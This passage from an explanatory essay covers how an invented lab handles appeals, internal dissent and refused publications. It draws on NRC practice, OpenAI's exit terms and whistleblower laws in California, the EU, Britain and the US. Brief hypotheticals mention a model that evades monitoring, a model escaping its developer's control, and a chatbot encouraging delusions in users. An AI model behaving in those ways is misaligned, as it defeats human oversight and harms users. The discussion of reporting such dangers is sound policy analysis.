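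An appeal can correct a wrong refusal, but it also gives a hazardous paper another chance to be released. The appendix, for example, needs approval from both the head of research and the biosecurity reviewer. At the error rates used earlier, they withhold 19% of harmless appendices and release 9% of hazardous ones. Suppose that every refused author appeals, and that the new readers judge independently with the same error rates.

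| Appeal rule | Harmless appendices still withheld | Hazardous appendices that get out |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 19% | 9% |
| One new reader can release | 2% | 36% |
| Two new readers must agree | 4% | 17% |
| Three new readers must agree | 5% | 11% |

Letting one new reader overrule the first two would quadruple the number of hazardous releases. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, because the author needs to find only one optimist. Requiring three to agree would still allow most of the harmless appendices to be published, and would add far fewer hazardous ones. One reader is enough for a commercial restriction, because a mistake only costs the company money.

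The invented lab first spends about an hour checking the procedure behind the original decision. If it finds that a decision-maker had a conflict of interest, it restarts the decision process without that person. Otherwise, the appeal moves to a fresh review.

### A channel for dissent

Some authors will lose their appeals and still think the lab is wrong. A dissent channel lets them put that on record without fear of punishment, even if the decision doesn't change. Reviewers can also use it when they think the lab has published something it shouldn't have.

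The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the safety of nuclear power plants, has a well-developed process for internal objections. An employee can object to a draft through the "non-concurrence process", or to an established position by filing a "differing professional opinion". For example, staff used the second route after an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde power station. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for up to ten days without the generator, and the owner asked for up to 62. *NRC’s Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that at least one staff member formally opposed the agency's approval of the request.

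NRC (2023) sets out how such an opinion moves through the agency:

1. The employee describes the position she disagrees with, what could go wrong and what she would do instead. She can suggest people for the panel.
2. A panel, normally of three, includes someone from her list if she supplied one. No member should have authority over her, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position.
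3. She and the panel agree on a short summary of the issues. The panel isn't supposed to consider her qualifications or motives.
4. The panel sends a report to a senior manager, who can reject its advice but must explain the decision clearly enough for an independent reader to follow.
5. She has 15 working days to appeal to the agency's top official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

The agreed summary would have been useful at Google, where Chatterjee and his managers were arguing about chip design, fraud and his manners at the same time. The NRC keeps such issues separate by sending accusations of misconduct to its inspector general. It also asks employees to leave people's names out of the technical argument.

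The programme has weaknesses too. The senior manager who decides normally runs the office that produced the disputed position, so he may be defending his own staff's work. The panel should give the employee its report, though, so she would know if he had ignored its findings. The employee must also keep carrying out the decision she opposes. The rules forbid reprisals, but the agency was worried enough about reprisals to complete a study of them in 2018. The NRC has also collected staff complaints about its dissent processes and drafted changes to address the most common ones.

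The other main complaint was that the process was slow. In 2023 the agency aimed to settle a differing opinion within 135 working days and an appeal within another 77, or about ten months in total. In June 2025, former commissioners, senior leaders and staff spent one of four workshop sessions on improving this and related processes (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). In March 2026 the agency cut the target for a differing opinion to between 11 and 21 working days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency now ranks each case by its importance for safety, and the staff assigned to a case work on nothing else.

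These targets may prove too ambitious. The agency tested its new methods on two objections to drafts and finished them in an average of 7.5 working days, compared with 59 in the past. But two cases is a very small sample, and neither objection challenged an established position.

Employees use the two processes about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. A dissent channel therefore needn't overwhelm an organisation, though low use could also mean that people are afraid to use it. The figures cover how often employees object and how long they wait for an answer, but not how often an objection changes a decision, so they can't show whether the programme improves the agency's decisions.

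The invented lab adopts the agreed summary and the written answer. A dissent is at most one page and doesn't repeat any hazardous detail. The head of research replies within 15 working days, and both texts go into the decision record. The auditors give the board a yearly count of dissents and check whether dissenters later received worse pay or ratings than similar colleagues. If a reviewer's dissent says that a paper already cleared for release is seriously hazardous, the dissent goes to the head of security the same day, because an answer three weeks later would be too late.

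### Delay and exposure

An appeal against a refusal doesn't delay anything the lab was about to publish, and the undisputed parts go ahead. This answers managers who may object that appeals slow everything down. Appeals mainly take up staff time. If ten authors a year appeal and each appeal takes other people 18 hours, the total is 180 hours, about a fifth of the time the lab's sorting system takes. Replacing one good researcher who left because nobody would listen to her would take much more.

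A fifteen-day appeal is still too slow for an author whose conference deadline is five days away, so the person hearing commercial appeals should decide urgent cases first. The lab can't safely rush hazard appeals in the same way, so some authors will miss a deadline.

A stronger objection is that an appeal exposes hazardous material to more people. Four people have read the protein paper's appendix in review. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it, as in the earlier invented example, three more readers for an appeal would raise the total risk from about 4% to 7%. It would be foolish to accept that added risk for every complaint.

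The lab can avoid much of this exposure by settling what it can without new readers. If the author claims that a passage is already public, someone who has read it can check her source. If she objects to a reviewer's conflict of interest, nobody needs to open the appendix. The three specialists read the appendix only if the dispute is about how dangerous it is, and they use the same secure machine as the first panel. An author who could not appeal might show the passage to friends outside the lab to find out whether the reviewers were right, which would be much worse.

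### The protein-design author's appeal

The author accepts most of the letter but challenges the six-month delay for the three training settings and the decision to withhold the connecting part of the appendix.

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | She receives the letter, and the approved text goes to the journal |
| 4 | She sends the head of research a recorded talk that she thinks reveals one of the settings |
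| 8 | The head of research replies that the talk gives only a range, so the setting stays out |
| 10 | She appeals on both points and chooses one of the three specialists |
| 11 | The scientist who hears commercial appeals checks the procedure and finds no fault |
| 13 | She, the head of research and the biosecurity reviewer agree on half a page that states the issues |
| 14–18 | The scientist studies the commercial record, and the specialists read the connecting part separately |
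| 20 | She receives both decisions |
| 24 | She files a dissent |

She argues that the patent lawyer was too optimistic when he gave competitors a 20% chance each month of working out the training settings. The lab had discovered five settings, and a rival published two of them within six weeks, which suggests a rate of about 30% a month. Five settings are a small sample, but the lawyer has no better evidence for his figure. At 30% a month, a four-month delay keeps 76% of the secret's value, slightly more than the lawyer expected to keep in six months. The scientist therefore cuts the delay to four months.

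On the appendix, she argues that any competent biologist could connect the public items in a few days. The specialist she chose agrees. The other two think few people could do it so quickly, and that the missing part would spare a malicious reader several failed attempts. The appendix stays under managed access because all three would have to agree to release it. The letter to her describes how they split and gives their reasons in general terms.

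The appeal took 18 hours of other people's time. Specialists spent 12 of those hours, which cost $3,600 at an invented rate of $300 an hour. In her dissent, she predicts that someone else will publish the connecting part within a year. The lab attaches the dissent to the decision record, so whoever reviews the restriction after 12 months will have to check whether she was right.

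## When the internal appeal fails

The protein paper's author has lost her appeal over the appendix, and an author at a real lab may not get an appeal. She can still take her name off the paper, publish a reduced version, write to the board, resign and redo the work elsewhere, report to a regulator or talk to a reporter. Few of these options get a blocked paper published, and some could get her fired or sued.

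### Staying at the company

It makes sense for a researcher to take her name off a paper if the company wants to publish a version she thinks is misleading. This is fairly safe, but she loses the credit, and readers won't know why her name is missing. It achieves nothing if the company has blocked the whole paper.

A reduced version leaves out the disputed part. The company still has to approve it, but often will. However, the cut can change what the paper seems to show. If a product failed one of ten tests and the company removes that test, every remaining sentence is true, but readers will conclude that the product works. An author should turn down a cut like this unless the paper mentions the omission.

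The board will rarely want to settle a dispute about a benchmark. It is more likely to take up a letter about a serious danger or a false statement to investors. Writing to the directors is also risky. Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee in the month he said he would go to the board, though by his account the company gave a different reason.

### Resigning and redoing the work

An author who resigns no longer needs the company's approval to publish new work, but she still has to keep most of her promises about the old work. Her duty to protect trade secrets usually lasts as long as they stay secret. Her confidentiality agreement may cover other information, sometimes for a fixed number of years. The drafts, data and code belong to the company, so she can't take them with her.

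A researcher who leaves the lab keeps her general skills and anything the public already knows, so she can often study the same question again. This is easiest when she needs neither the company's data nor its methods. For example, an economist can study AI's effect on jobs from public statistics, and the economist Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR. It is much harder for someone who develops training methods. Even knowledge of which approaches failed can be a trade secret, because it saves a competitor from trying them. If her new paper resembles the blocked one, she may have to show where each idea came from, and dated notes would help.

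A general warning is simpler because it doesn't have to reveal a company secret. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a public thread that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But such a warning can't replace a blocked paper, because readers can't check it against data they haven't seen.

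### OpenAI's exit terms and the "right to warn"

Unlike a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement agreement can forbid criticism of the company, even when the criticism is an opinion or is based on public facts.

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

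OpenAI backed down in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported on the terms. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI told former employees they could keep their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless those terms were mutual. It didn't release them from confidentiality.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked AI companies for four promises:

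- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people have earned
- to set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former employees raise them in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

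The last request is the most controversial, because the employee would decide both that the other routes had failed and that the information was safe to publish. The letter asked people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but a company that agreed to the request would still be trusting every employee's judgement about hazards.

Companies have since accepted parts of this. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that offers employees an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that their contracts can't stop them from reporting to government agencies. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google has been slower, and in autumn 2026 it was still arguing with its British researchers about a lifelong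 ban on criticism.

These promises help someone who wants to warn about a danger, but they do little for an author whose company blocked her paper to protect a trade secret. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's promise gives her permission to publish.

### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower law protects people from punishment when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A paper refused on commercial grounds usually contains nothing its author could report. The protein paper's three training settings are valuable, but they reveal no danger or breach of the law. The appendix is even less likely to qualify, because its author argues that it is harmless.

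Some commercially awkward papers reveal a danger. For example, to protect sales, a lab might block a study showing that its chatbot encourages delusions in some users. The table shows roughly how the main laws would treat an employee who reported this.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report | Does the chatbot study qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company | Probably not |
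| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A breach of any law | Government agencies and some people inside the company | Only if the company seems to have broken a law |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act or of certain other EU rules | The company or an authority, and sometimes the public | Only if it points to such a breach |
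| UK protected-disclosure law | Employees and some other workers | Danger to anyone's health or safety, a crime or another legal breach | The employer or a listed regulator, and sometimes the press | Probably |
| Proposed US Act, not yet law | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to deal with a serious danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and some people inside the company | Probably, if the company ignored the danger |

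### California

SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. They apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold, though more companies have probably passed it since.

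AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Delusions among chatbot users wouldn't normally fit, because they are spread over many separate cases. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large.

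SB 53 is a poor fit for papers because the danger has to come from a general-purpose model, and a protein-design model probably isn't general enough. A reviewer who thought the lab was about to publish a dangerous appendix might therefore have no protection under this part of the law, even though reporting that danger is her job.

The protection for reporting catastrophic risks also covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a dangerous loss of control over a model. This group might include most people who work on safety or only a small team, and LawAI expects a court may have to decide. The protection excludes contractors and outside evaluators. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators narrowed eligibility in late amendments.

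An employee who reports a blocked paper is most likely to have whistleblower protection if the paper is a safety study. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company has told the public that its model can't evade monitoring, and the blocked study shows that it can, any employee can report the false statement under the state's general whistleblower law. The company could argue that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, but that would be hard to defend if its managers had already read the study. The employee would be protected for reporting the statement to the authorities, but neither law would let her publish the study herself.

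Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for the employees who handle these risks. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates, and the company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those a report accuses. The channel is a useful way to reach the board, but a report could take three months to get there.

An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that her report contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. This matters because motives are hard to prove. For example, an outsider can't tell who is right in a case that Sayidali and colleagues describe. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child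 safety. The company said that her complaints were unrelated to the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with more than $500 million in revenue. Damages from a lawsuit could be larger. A report may also result in no action. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports it has reviewed, which should give the first official picture of how people use the system.

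### The European Union and Britain

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. An employee needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online reporting tool in November 2025.

She can go public if the authority hasn't taken appropriate action in time, generally within three months. She can do so sooner if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that an authority would retaliate against her or be unlikely to deal with the breach. The directive also overrides confidentiality agreements, but only for information she reasonably thinks she has to disclose to reveal the breach. That might cover a paragraph from a blocked paper but not the whole paper.

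A blocked paper could qualify if it showed, for instance, that the company had hidden a serious incident involving one of its most powerful general-purpose models. The AI Act largely exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research, so many papers about unreleased models would not qualify. But the directive also covers EU rules on product safety and consumer protection, which might apply to the chatbot study.

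British law is wider in one important way, since it also covers dangers that involve no breach of the law. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her information is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is, or is likely to be, in danger. The danger can be to one person, whereas California requires danger to more than 50.

A researcher in Britain can take her concern to her employer or to a regulator that the government has listed for that subject. Britain has no single AI regulator, so she may struggle to know which one to approach. To be protected if she goes to a newspaper, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and she can't be acting for personal gain. Usually she must also have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and a tribunal must find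 her choice reasonable. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious matters. Most self-employed contractors have no protection.

### The proposed US Act

Federal law has no general whistleblower protection for employees of private companies. Republican senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill part of this gap.

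The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines an "AI violation" to include any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. A person who wins a retaliation case would get her job back and double her lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The Act would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who can act on them, but it doesn't mention reporters or publication.

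The bill has wide support outside Congress, including a letter from 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add almost the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to speed up his original bill through unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

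If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, senators will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Congress could also weaken California's rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposal to replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal ones. A more recent version would reportedly displace only less strict state laws.

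### When the company is right

An author who has lost every appeal may be wrong that her paper should be published. If she posts it anyway, she illustrates the unilateralist's curse: when each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member may go ahead with something the others rightly judged harmful.

A final refusal can deserve weight even when the author feels sure it is wrong. After the first decision and an appeal to three specialists, the invented lab still withholds about 5% of harmless appendices and 89% of hazardous ones. If one appendix in ten is hazardous, the lab withholds about 46 harmless ones and 89 hazardous ones out of every 1,000 it reviews. An author who ignored the final refusal would therefore release something hazardous about two times in three.

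If only one appendix in 100 is hazardous, the figure falls to about 15%. It would also be lower if the reviewers made the same mistakes or wanted to protect a product. An author should therefore take a refusal on hazard grounds much more seriously from independent specialists than from a communications department.

Strong whistleblower protection can be compatible with sound refusals to publish, because an employee can report a danger without publishing the dangerous content. A regulator can receive the report in confidence, and the employee can often describe the problem without including the sensitive passage. California exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from public records requests. US trade secret law also lets people disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An unfounded report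 wastes some of the regulator's time, but that is a smaller harm than posting a dangerous appendix online, which can't be undone.

Speaking to the press is somewhere between the two. A reporter may agree to leave out a dangerous detail, but he may not recognise one, and he has no duty to keep the company's secrets. An employee can tell a reporter that the company blocked a study, and what kind of problem the study found, without handing it over. This may still break her confidentiality agreement, so she should see a lawyer first.

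### The protein-design author's choice

The author keeps her name on the paper because the published version is accurate. Resigning over the training settings would be pointless, since they will be public within four months.

She could leave and reconstruct the connecting part of the appendix from public sources. But she has already read the lab's version and promised to keep it confidential, so she would have trouble proving that she hadn't used it. She also can't be sure that the two specialists who disagreed with her are wrong. The laws above probably wouldn't protect her if she posted it.

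She can tell a reporter that the lab withheld part of the appendix, because the paper already explains how vetted researchers can apply for it. She stays at the lab and waits for the review, which is due after 12 months. If the lab misses that date, she can go to the auditors.
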